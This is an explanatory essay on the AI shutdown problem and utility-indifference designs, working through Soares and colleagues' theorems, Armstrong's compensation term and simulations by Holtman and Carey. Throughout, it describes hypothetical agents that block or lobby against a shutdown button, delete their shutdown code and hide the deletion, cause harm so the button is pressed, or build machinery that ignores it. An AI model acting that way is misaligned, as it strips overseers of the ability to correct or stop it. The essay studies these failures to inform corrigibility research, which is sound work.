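# Utility indifference for shutdown buttons: building an agent that switches between two utility functions

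## The shutdown problem and what a solution must do

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that does useful work, shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and tries neither to cause nor to prevent the press. *Corrigibility* (2015) gave the problem the form that most later work starts from. Its authors were Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

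One family of proposed solutions is called utility indifference. The designer gives the agent one goal to pursue while the button is unpressed and another to pursue after a press, and ensures that the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, Armstrong first proposed this approach. In another proposal from the entry, the agent plans for both states of the button, giving each a fixed weight regardless of the real probability of a press. Both proposals assume a particular model of how an agent chooses.

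### Expected utility

In that picture the agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Usually the agent cannot be sure which outcome an action will lead to. So it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

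EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o.

An agent's choices depend on the sizes of its utilities as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker takes the umbrella. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for staying dry without it and 2 for getting wet. The outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4, so the walker leaves it at home. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant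 to all of them, changes no choices. Both facts matter when a designer puts two utility functions, each with its own arbitrary scale, into one agent.

Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for how it scores actions. For example, it wants the door open if actions that open the door score higher than actions that leave it shut. This implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings or consciousness.

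### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

Suppose a robot gets utility 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for failing to. It estimates a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way to the kitchen. If it sets off at once, its expected utility is at most 0.9. If it first disables its off-switch, and doing so carries no penalty, its expected utility can rise to 1. The goal of delivering coffee therefore gives the robot a reason to disable the switch, even though it has no goal of surviving.

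The coffee robot comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though the numbers here are only for illustration. His line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" has become a slogan. Russell expects machines to protect themselves given "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer quotes the passage in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) and draws attention to the phrase "more or less", which leaves room for exceptions.

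Omohundro (2008) had already made the general case with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone else's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued more briefly that if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play without power, then it should keep itself running. By the same reasoning, it should resist any new goal that would mean less chess. Omohundro acknowledged exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems.

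An incentive of this sort matters only if the agent can act on it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that poses no difficulty, because it does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. An agent that understands its situation and has some ability to affect the world, however, might disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server, block access to its power supply, or make promises or threats to the people in charge of the button.

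The step from "staying on would help" to "the agent will resist" is open to challenge. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respect for people's preferences, could conflict with self-preservation. Survival could serve one goal without serving the whole set, so the argument needs premises about which goals the agent has and how much each one weighs. It needs stronger premises still to conclude that agents would resist shutdown even when their own actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine a related claim and finds some support for it, because even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that preserve those desires.

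Thorstad's criticism has force against confident predictions about real systems, but less against the design problem, because the button exists for cases where the programmers have got the goal wrong. In a deliberately oversimplified example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, leave it uncertain about what satisfies them, and assume that they can correct it by expressing their displeasure. The agent tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Its goal concerns human welfare, but that doesn't make it any safer to switch off. A better goal might also protect the button, but programmers who knew they had written one would have little need for a button.

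### Code that the agent would want to keep

A few lines of code that suspend the program when someone presses the shutdown button are enough for a simple program. They are not enough for an agent that can read and rewrite its own code, because it may want to remove those lines. Alignment theorists call an agent reflectively consistent if it would want to leave its code alone when given the chance to change it.

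Arbital's entry presents a version of the argument using an agent that runs code P and pursues some goal U effectively. The agent has no reason to modify itself, because a change would probably lead to less U, so P is reflectively consistent. A programmer then adds a shutdown function to P, producing P′. The agent still has U as its goal, still searches for ways to achieve it, and uses it to decide which code to keep. If the agent understands what the shutdown function does, it can infer that running the function would greatly reduce U. Deleting the function is therefore a way to achieve U, and so is hiding the deletion from the programmers, who would otherwise restore the function.

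Swapping goals directly runs into the same trouble. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky look back on their early work and imagine a programmer who proposes a line of code that replaces one utility function with another at the press of a button. Until the press, the agent judges everything by the first function, and by that standard the replacement is a loss. An agent that finds the relevant lines will delete them. (A real system might have no legible lines to delete, but thwarting the mechanism some other way would serve the agent equally well.)

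Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button, or building a new machine without a button would leave the underlying incentive in place. An agent that expects its programmers to replace its goal still gains by misleading them, so it will look for ways to do so that fall outside their definition of deception. Even if it never finds one, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

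They want an agent that never has this incentive. In Arbital's notation, the agent would run a third piece of code, P\*, built around a modified utility function U\*, such that an agent maximising U\* would want its code to be P\*. Shutting down after a button press is now part of the agent's goal, so it keeps its shutdown function for the same reason that the coffee robot keeps its wheels, and it would write one if it noticed that the function was missing. However, if the agent expects more utility with the button pressed than unpressed, or the reverse, it still has a motive to control the button before it is pressed.

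### A model in three steps

To make these ideas precise, Soares and colleagues reduce the agent's whole career to three steps.

1. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set of options.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it learns which of the two happened (and perhaps other things besides).
3. The agent takes a second and final action, a2.

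For each first action the agent has a probability for every observation that might follow, written p(o ; a1). Its utility function, U(a1, o, a2), gives a number to the complete sequence. The agent reasons from the end backwards. For each pair of a1 and o it finds the second action with the highest utility, A2(a1, o). It then chooses the first action that maximises

Σ p(o ; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)),

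the average utility over all observations if it responds to each of them in the best way.

In this model, the agent obeys or disobeys through its second action, when it either shuts down or carries on. It can tamper through its first action, a1, which affects the probability that the button is pressed. For example, it might jam the button, or charm or frighten the programmers. The utility function must also take a1 into account, because the first action can have lasting effects. If the agent uses it to start a helper program that has no shutdown button, shutting down the original machine at the third step would leave the helper running.

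Allowing only one button press, at one known moment, is a severe simplification. The formal model in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) also has a single yes-or-no instruction, which they justify as a snapshot of a longer process in which the system could shut down at any moment. Their model includes the human's actual utility, with zero as the neutral level, and an agent solves the problem if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Soares and colleagues (2015) judge the agent by its incentives, and their model includes only the programmers' attempt to write down what they want.

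### Two utility functions and five requirements

That attempt is the normal utility function, U_N, which the agent should pursue if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues describe it as a first stab, possibly flawed and therefore untrusted. Beside it stands the shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down and which the agent should pursue after a press. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

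1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors (other programs or machines, or modified versions of itself) only in so far as they obey the button too.
5. In everything else, the agent maximises U_N.

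Without the fifth requirement, a machine that never did anything would pass. There is a good argument for keeping the third requirement, at least for agents whose judgement nobody trusts yet. An agent that values shutdown too highly, and cannot reach the button itself, has a reason to do something alarming so that people will press it. The third requirement may look less urgent than the second, and Thorstad drops it from his own formulation because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe.

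Soares and colleagues concede that the fourth and fifth requirements are in tension. Making sure that every new machine obeys the button takes time and effort that an agent could otherwise use to pursue U_N. They cannot tell the agent to do whatever it takes, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked. The paper leaves open how much time and effort the agent should devote to this.

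The five requirements cover only part of what "Corrigibility" means by a corrigible agent, which is one that tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Such an agent would also avoid deceiving its programmers in general, and would repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault. Thornley uses a narrower definition, in which the agent must shut down when the button is pressed, must not try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. His definition doesn't cover repairs or successors.

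### Why U_S is hard to write

Shutdown is easy to describe for a program that runs on a single computer and has barely affected the outside world. It means saving the program's state to disk and cutting the power. Soares and colleagues then consider an agent that has started to construct a building and is controlling heavy machinery when the shutdown signal comes. If it stops controlling the machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. Perhaps it should take down what it has built, but then parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days after the signal. A rule that requires it to dispose of dangerous materials invites solutions that fit the wording but defeat the purpose.

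A U_S that rewards only the agent's being off fails in another way. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an agent that, before powering down, builds a second system to use all the matter in the universe to guard against an accidental restart. Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down and lists similar hazards: the AI might blow up the world, release other powerful systems to confirm that it had really stopped, or delay stopping while it rearranged its surroundings so that the plan could not fail. A capable agent that aims to be certain of staying off can therefore have plenty of use for resources and helpers, even though Omohundro named the goal of turning oneself off as an exception to the usual drives.

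Indifference to everything does not work either. If U_S gave all outcomes the same number, every action would tie for best. The Arbital entry warns that the agent's internal processes might then continue on their own, with results that could be coherent and harmful. A usable U_S has to pick out harmless behaviour specifically, even in an agent intelligent enough to do nearly anything else. The entry recommends working on plain shutdown first, rather than the more ambitious "abort", in which the agent would safely unwind its earlier plans and save its log files before suspending itself.

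The indifference designs set all of this aside. They assume that someone has already supplied a satisfactory U_S, and they address only the switch from one utility function to the other. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. It lets people work on two hard problems separately, but any guarantee a design offers about behaviour after the press depends on how good U_S is.

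### The button as a toy model

Soares and colleagues say twice in the paper that they do not expect to fit real machines with such buttons. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that fits into a small formal model, and they thought it quite likely that any eventual theory of correction would look nothing like a combination of U_N and U_S. Soares and Yudkowsky later compared the exercise to a physics textbook problem about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope. They argue that someone who cannot handle the sphere will do worse with a real object, and that problems in the toy model suggest problems outside it.

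The comparison supports them only up to a point. The toy model is simpler than a real system, but it also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and a difficulty that comes from that assumption might not arise for another kind of agent. The 2015 paper acknowledges that further solutions may mean abandoning utility maximisation altogether, though it suggests no replacement.

Soares and Yudkowsky also came to regret the word "shutdown" and wish they had called the puzzle something like the "preference-learning problem". "Shutdown" made the point easy to see, but they wanted something more general, an agent that takes one yes-or-no answer from the people around it and lets that answer change what it wants, without first rigging the answer or removing the mechanism that receives it.

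## Joining the two utility functions with a plain switch

The simplest way to combine U_N and U_S is to score each outcome with whichever function fits the state of the button in that outcome:

U = U_N in outcomes where the button stays unpressed,

U = U_S in outcomes where somebody presses it.

With a plain switch, the agent keeps the same utility function, U, throughout, rather than having code replace one utility function with another. The button's state is a fact about the world that U depends on, much as the value of leaving an umbrella at home depends on whether it rains.

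Soares and colleagues study this plain switch in a simplified version of their three-step model. At the second step, the agent learns only whether the programmers have pressed the button. After a press, U_S gives a high value, c, to any final action that counts as shutting down and a lower value to every other final action.

### What the switch gets right

By the third step the agent can no longer affect the button. If the button has been pressed, U_S applies to every outcome the agent can still reach, so the agent shuts down. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

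As with the modified code P\*, the agent has a reason to keep the switch. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an agent that maximises such a combined function and builds other AIs to help it. The agent would give these helpers the combined function too, because a helper that kept pursuing U_N after the button was pressed would lower the combined score.

But the simplified U_S ignores helpers, so an agent could leave a helper with no shutdown button running and still receive c. Even with a better U_S, a disobedient helper lowers the agent's utility only if somebody presses the button, so the agent has less reason to avoid building one as a press becomes less likely. The agent may also be able to change how likely a press is.

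### The incentive to interfere

At the first step both functions count, each weighted by the probability that it will apply. For a first action a, the expected utility is

EU(a) = P(no press given a) × v_N(a) + P(press given a) × c,

where v_N(a) is the U_N score that the agent gets if it takes action a, nobody presses the button, and it then finishes as well as it can. The lower number in U_S has dropped out, since the agent knows that it would shut down after a press.

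The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. An agent has a task worth 10, and the probability that the button is pressed is 0.5. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can give up 1 unit of the task's value to interfere. Blocking the button lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, and trying to have the button pressed raises it to 0.9.

Suppose shutdown is worth 4. Leaving the button alone gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while blocking it gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent blocks it. The same sum for other values of shutdown gives:

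| Worth of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Have it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **7** | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 14 | 12 | 9.5 | **13.5** |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

When c is 14, the agent accepts a loss to have the button pressed, and when c is 10, it does best by leaving the button alone. All three agents would behave identically after a press, because each ranks shutting down above everything else. The size of c matters only because the same agent uses both U_S and U_N.

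### Theorems 1 and 2

The 2015 paper proves that this happens in general. Let v be the U_N score of the agent's default action if nobody presses the button, and let p be the probability, under that action, that nobody does. Blocking costs k units of U_N and raises the probability of no press by d. The two expected utilities are

EU(default) = p × v + (1 − p) × c

EU(block) = (p + d) × (v − k) + (1 − p − d) × c.

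Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

EU(block) − EU(default) = d × (v − k − c) − p × k.

The agent gains an extra chance d of getting v − k instead of c, and it pays k in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The difference is positive whenever

c < v − k − pk/d.

By Theorem 1, every such blocking action has a threshold shutdown reward below which the agent prefers blocking to the default. In the example, the threshold is 10 − 1 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75.

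Theorem 2 covers an action that costs k and *lowers* the probability of no press by d. The same subtraction gives

EU(have it pressed) − EU(default) = d × (c − v) − (p − d) × k,

which is positive whenever

c > v + (p − d)k/d.

So the shutdown reward also has an upper threshold, above which the agent prefers to have the button pressed. In the example it is 10 + 0.1/0.4 = 10.25. Soares and colleagues say only that this proof is symmetric to the other, but the thresholds are not equally far from 10, because the agent loses k only if the button stays unpressed. It will probably lose k if it blocks the button, and probably won't if it gets the button pressed.

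For the same reason, penalties for interfering are better at deterring the agent from preventing a press than from causing one. Suppose the programmers write a penalty of 2 into U_N for any interference, so that interfering now lowers U_N by 3 in total. The thresholds move to 3.25 and 10.75. With shutdown worth 4, the agent now leaves the button alone, because that has an expected utility of 7, compared with 6.7 for preventing a press. With shutdown worth 14, the agent still has the button pressed, for an expected utility of 13.3 compared with 12 for leaving it alone, because a press switches off U_N, which contains the penalty.

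Each theorem compares only one costly action with one default, and Soares and colleagues point out that such an action need not be manipulative. For instance, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent obey the button, which might make the programmers less inclined to press it. Thornley later proved a more general two-sided result. Thorstad objects to it that an agent that cares about people's requests may dislike tampering with the button. In an agent with a plain switch, that dislike could enter U_N as a large k. This would widen the range of safe values for c, but the dislike would be part of a function that the programmers don't trust.

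### A balance at one moment

The obvious repair is to set c equal to the highest U_N score available if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues propose exactly this for the stripped-down model. If M is that highest score, then with c = M the expected utility of any first action becomes

EU(a) = M − P(no press given a) × (M − v_N(a)).

No action can score more than M. The best action according to U_N scores exactly M, however it affects the probability of a press, so the agent never gains by sacrificing anything to change that probability.

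The less utility the agent loses by interfering, the more exact the balance must be. If interfering loses it 1 unit, any shutdown value between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent in the example away from the button. If it loses only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that a rough match may be enough when manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but that c has to be closer to M as that loss gets smaller. A more capable agent would presumably find ways to manipulate people at less loss to itself, so it would need a more exact balance.

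Even a perfect balance gives the agent no reason to *avoid* a press. If an action makes the press certain, the last term in the formula is zero and the action scores M, however much of the task it ruins. Doing the work properly also scores M, so U barely meets the requirement that it give the agent no reason to press its own button.

### Good luck and setbacks

Programmers who want to build in this constant need to know M before they turn the agent on. Arbital's entry on utility indifference rejects the plain switch because programmers can't foresee the best plans the agent will find and therefore can't scale the two functions to match.

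Even if they guess right, the agent's prospects can change between when they set the balance and when the button might be pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an indifferent agent that wins the lottery, which raises the utility it can expect from carrying on. In the example, suppose good luck raises the task's worth from 10 to 30 while shutdown stays at 10. Leaving the button alone now gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, and blocking it gives 0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 10 = 27.1. An agent that was safe before now resists being switched off, although nobody has changed its code.

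A setback gives the agent the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. If the task's worth falls to 2, leaving the button alone gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and trying to have it pressed gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that matching the two scales can work "for a single moment, but not much longer".

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that can use political lobbying to influence when people press a button. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can predict the future of its small world perfectly. A petrol car earns it 2 before people press a "stop petrol car production" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for the button to be pressed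 earlier or later.

Once people pressed the button, the agent always switched immediately to electric cars. Before that, it lobbied for delay in every run in which lobbying had any effect. When each attempt delayed the press by at least 1.5 steps, people never pressed the button. The most influential agent, which could delay the press by five steps per attempt, lobbied only about once every five steps and built cars at full capacity the rest of the time. Judging danger by lobbying effort would therefore make more influential agents look safer.

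Holtman then varied what an electric car earned after the press, from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press below 2 and an earlier one above 2. At exactly 2, the amount a petrol car earned before the press, it did neither. The steps are too coarse to show how wide the safe range is, but on both sides of it the agent behaves as the two theorems predict.

### Harm as a way to get the button pressed

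Wanting to be switched off can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button may cause harm on purpose so that people press it. If the agent can reach the button, it will press it itself, and the programmers lose some work.

In the example, the task is worth 2 after the setback and shutdown is worth 10. Suppose the agent can raise the probability of a press to 0.9 by doing damage that U_N counts as a loss of k. Its expected utility is then 0.1 × (2 − k) + 0.9 × 10, which is more than the 6 it gets by leaving the button alone as long as k is less than 32. The agent would therefore accept damage worth up to sixteen times its remaining task. If the damage made a press certain, no amount would deter the agent, because U_N would have no weight in its expected utility. A U_S that also counted earlier damage would help, if its designers had anticipated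 the kind of damage the agent chose.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think designers can manage this danger. They even propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and arranging each AI's surroundings so that doing its job is the easiest way to reach that goal. They imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures instead, so that people will turn it off. The designers turn it off, then build a new version that gains less from misbehaving. For example, they might respond to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is too weak to manipulate anyone, but doesn't yet shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether any such arrangement would work on a superintelligent agent.

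This reply is reasonable for disturbing pictures, where the first failure does little damage and the designers can learn from it. It is less reassuring for an agent with a plain switch. Goldstein and Robinson's AI wants to be shut down from the start, and its designers have prepared for that. The switched agent may start wanting to be shut down halfway through a job because something has gone wrong, and its designers will have arranged its surroundings for an agent with no interest in the button.

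### Who should set the balance

If people fix the reward for shutdown in advance, it goes out of date as the agent's prospects change. They could choose it later, when they know how those prospects have turned out, but Holtman points out that the agent would then have a reason to lobby over the choice. The next design therefore needs a balancing term that the agent recalculates from its own expectations as they change. Holtman credits this idea to Armstrong, who realised that the programmers don't need to know the right number if they can tell the agent how to work it out.

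## Adding a compensation term for shutdown

The idea of letting the agent calculate the balancing term itself goes back to Armstrong (2010), *Utility indifference*, a short report with the same title as the Arbital entry. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a detonator, ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. The explosives offer little protection if the AI can take control of the detonator or the person. Programmers could remove its reason to seize control by making it value destruction exactly as much as successful defection. But they would need to know how much it valued defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set that value to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong's rule doesn't require them to know the value, so they can apply it to a utility function too complicated for them to understand.

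### One utility function and a chance event

The report uses a single utility function, u, which gives a number to every possible world (a complete course of events). The explosives go off if a chance event, X, comes out as 1 rather than 0. The adjustment takes four steps.

1. Sort the worlds in which X happens into groups, so that all the worlds in a group share the same history up to X.
2. Split each group E into E1, where X comes out as 1, and E0, where it comes out as 0.
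3. Work out U(E1) and U(E0), the average utility in each half, weighting each world by its probability.
4. In the worlds of E1, replace u with v = u − U(E1) + U(E0). Everywhere else, let v = u.

Suppose an AI that has just defected can expect a utility of 100 if the explosives fail, while one that has worked honestly can expect 20. Either can expect 0 if the explosives go off. The rule adds 100 to the utility of worlds where the explosives go off after the AI defects, and 20 where they go off after it works honestly. Each explosion is then worth as much to the AI as survival would have been at that point in that history.

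The proof of indifference is short. In E0 the average of v is U(E0), because nothing has changed there. In E1 the average of u is U(E1), so the average of v is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is also U(E0). If p is the probability that X comes out as 1, the expected value of v over the whole group is

p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0).

The probability p has dropped out, so the AI has nothing to gain by changing it. It plans as if the explosives were sure to fail. This doesn't make it cooperative, since it would still have reason to hide a planned defection from anyone who could stop it by other means.

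Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. One reason was to keep p constant. Another was to avoid dividing zero by zero, which an AI would have to do if it became certain that X would be 1 and needed the average utility of a set of impossible worlds. A lemma in Armstrong's report adds a practical advantage. Since nothing that happens before a quantum measurement is correlated with its result, the AI can group several histories, correct them all by the same amount, and refine the correction later without having made a mistake.

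People decide whether to press a shutdown button based on what the agent has done and what has happened around it, and a capable agent can influence both.

### From one function to two

Arbital's entry credits the 2010 report with a formula for switching between two utility functions. In this formula, as Arbital gives it, the agent follows U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + θ if somebody does, where

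θ = max E[U_N given a] − max E[U_S given a],

the most utility that the agent can expect under U_N minus the most that it can expect under U_S. No such formula appears in the report. It has no second utility function, and its correction compares two outcomes of one event by the standard of u alone.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) introduced the change of utility function. The paper examines agents that learn their values, and their motive to influence what they learn. In one example, an agent gives equal weight to the hypotheses that cake is good and that death is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks for guidance, it will be told that cake is right. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 at half weight, so it prefers not to ask. To remove such motives,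 Armstrong adapted his earlier idea into an agent that purely maximises one utility function before a change of values and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Soares and colleagues put a version of this into their three-step model. They add to U_S a correction, f(a1), that depends on the agent's first action:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody does.

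They want the agent to expect the same utility in both cases, whatever it did first. Writing the bar for "given", this means

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1),

and rearranging gives the compensation term:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The compensation term has two parts. The bonus, E[U_N | no press; a1], gives the agent after a press the utility it could have expected under U_N without one, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press. The penalty, E[U_S | press; a1], subtracts the utility the agent expects from U_S, so the agent has no reason to cause the press either. The programmers no longer have to match the scales of the two functions, because multiplying U_S by a hundred also multiplies the penalty by a hundred.

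The agent can calculate f even though this definition looks circular. The calculation requires the agent to predict its own final action, which depends on U, which contains f. But f depends only on a1, which is fixed by the time the agent chooses its final action. After a press, f therefore adds the same constant to every option and doesn't affect the choice. So the agent can work out its best final action from U_S alone, then use that prediction to calculate f.

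### What the formula achieves

Three theorems describe the resulting agent. Theorem 3 says that after a press it chooses its final action exactly as an agent with only U_S would. Theorem 4 concerns the first action. With compensation, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a1] if somebody presses the button and the same amount if nobody does, so this is simply what the action is worth:

EU(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1].

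The agent prefers whichever first action scores higher by this measure, regardless of how much either action changes the probability of a press. Theorem 5 restates this result in terms of behaviour. Before the time when the button can be pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press it. If nobody does, the agent continues to maximise U_N.

The example from the plain switch shows the difference. The task is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and interfering with the button in either direction reduces utility by 1.

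| First action | Chance of a press | Worth if no press | Worth after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 4 + 6 | **10** |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 9 | 4 + 5 | 9 |
| Have it pressed | 0.9 | 9 | 4 + 5 | 9 |

Under the plain switch, blocking the button scored 8.5 and leaving it alone scored 7. With the compensation term, both kinds of interference score 9 and leaving the button alone scores 10. If shutdown is worth 14 instead of 4, the compensation becomes −4 or −5 and the totals stay the same. Good or bad luck with the task doesn't change the one-point gap either, because the compensation adjusts to the agent's prospects. If the task's worth rises to 30, leaving the button alone scores 30 and interfering scores 29. If it falls to 2, the scores are 2 and 1.

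### A small gain from avoiding the button

The agent leaves the button alone in this example because interfering with it would lower the expected U_N score. Suppose it could instead melt the button down for parts and finish the task slightly better, for a total of 10.1. By Theorem 4, it would do so, because only the expected U_N score affects its choice.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same weakness in a small game. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI doesn't know what a human values and learns it from the human's behaviour.) In the game, the human gives the AI orders, and the AI has a one-in-ten chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. In one state, the button state, the human can order a shutdown and the AI's code forces it to obey, but the AI can take a route that bypasses this state.

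Carey first has the AI calculate its compensation on reaching the button state, so that shutting down there gives it the utility it would have expected from carrying on. If the detour slightly reduces the AI's utility, the AI goes to the button and the human can stop it when it is faulty, for an expected utility of 0.9. If the detour slightly increases the AI's utility, perhaps because the AI can use the button's hardware for something else, it takes the detour. In 5 per cent of games this ends in a loss of 50, lowering the human's average by 2.5. The human can never win more than 2, so no way of giving orders makes the game worth playing.

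The calculation could be done earlier, before the AI picks its route. Shutting down would then have the same utility as the best plan that avoids shutdown, including the detour. In the example with the melted button, both options would have a utility of 10.1. But if the agent is always exactly indifferent, the design no longer determines what it does. The human could break ties, but Carey points out in a footnote that ties would occur wherever the agent's actions could change the probability of shutdown. The agent would defer to the human in all those cases, so giving it any autonomy would have little point.

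### Machines that don't stop

Carey notes that the detour could equally represent an agent removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. Soares and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind, Theorem 6, which they illustrate with a construction project. An agent is about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery on a site. With some extra work, it can make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button.

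Say the extra work costs 0.1 under U_N, and that U_S counts it as a loss of 1,000 if the machines carry on after a press. These are the agent's calculations:

| Software | U_N if no press | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines carry on | 10 | −996 | 1,006 | **10** |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The disaster lowers U_S by 1,000, but the penalty in the compensation term shrinks by the same 1,000, and the bonus rises by 0.1. So the agent's total utility is 0.1 higher even in the worlds where somebody presses the button and the machines don't stop. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the saving under U_N and however large the loss under U_S.

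Once the agent has observed a press, it maximizes U_S and will halt the machines if it can, but by then it may no longer be able to.

Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign and quotes the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". It credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who pose a dilemma for an agent that makes several choices over time. If the agent holds θ fixed, it will disapprove of its own future versions, which will use a different θ. If it expects to recalculate θ, any damage to its future performance under U_S will increase its bonus. In the second case, according to Arbital, a self-modifying AI will not keep its shutdown function. Armstrong was more hopeful in 2010. He expected a self-improving AI to keep the adjustment as long as nothing in its surroundings made doing so a disadvantage, though he admitted this was not guaranteed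 and called for great care.

The fault is hard to remove because it follows from what the designers asked for. A true U_N maximiser would take the saving of 0.1, so an agent that behaves exactly like one before the press must take it too. The fourth and fifth requirements, already in tension, contradict each other here. Soares and colleagues say that the version in Armstrong's own 2015 paper avoids this failure but still makes agents act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

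### Pressing the button after bad news

The bad gambles come from the condition "given no press" in the formula. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that will press the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, the coin toss is independent of the button, so heads and tails are equally likely given no press, and the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so heads is certain given no press, and the action is worth 1 × 10 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm.

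The arm changes which worlds go into the bonus, but it doesn't make heads any more likely. With the arm in place, the coin lands heads and the agent wins in every world where the button isn't pressed. The agent then receives the value of those worlds as compensation when it loses. By Theorem 5, the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, so once it has tied the button to tails, it also acts as if tails cannot happen.

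The prize can be arbitrarily unlikely. An agent without an arm, offered either a certain 9 or a one-in-a-million chance of 10 with nothing otherwise, takes the 9. If it has an arm that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, the gamble is worth 10 to it, so it gambles and almost certainly ends up switched off with its task undone. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button for it. Under the plain switch, an agent could want to do this once a setback had occurred, but with the compensation term it makes the commitment while everything is still going well.

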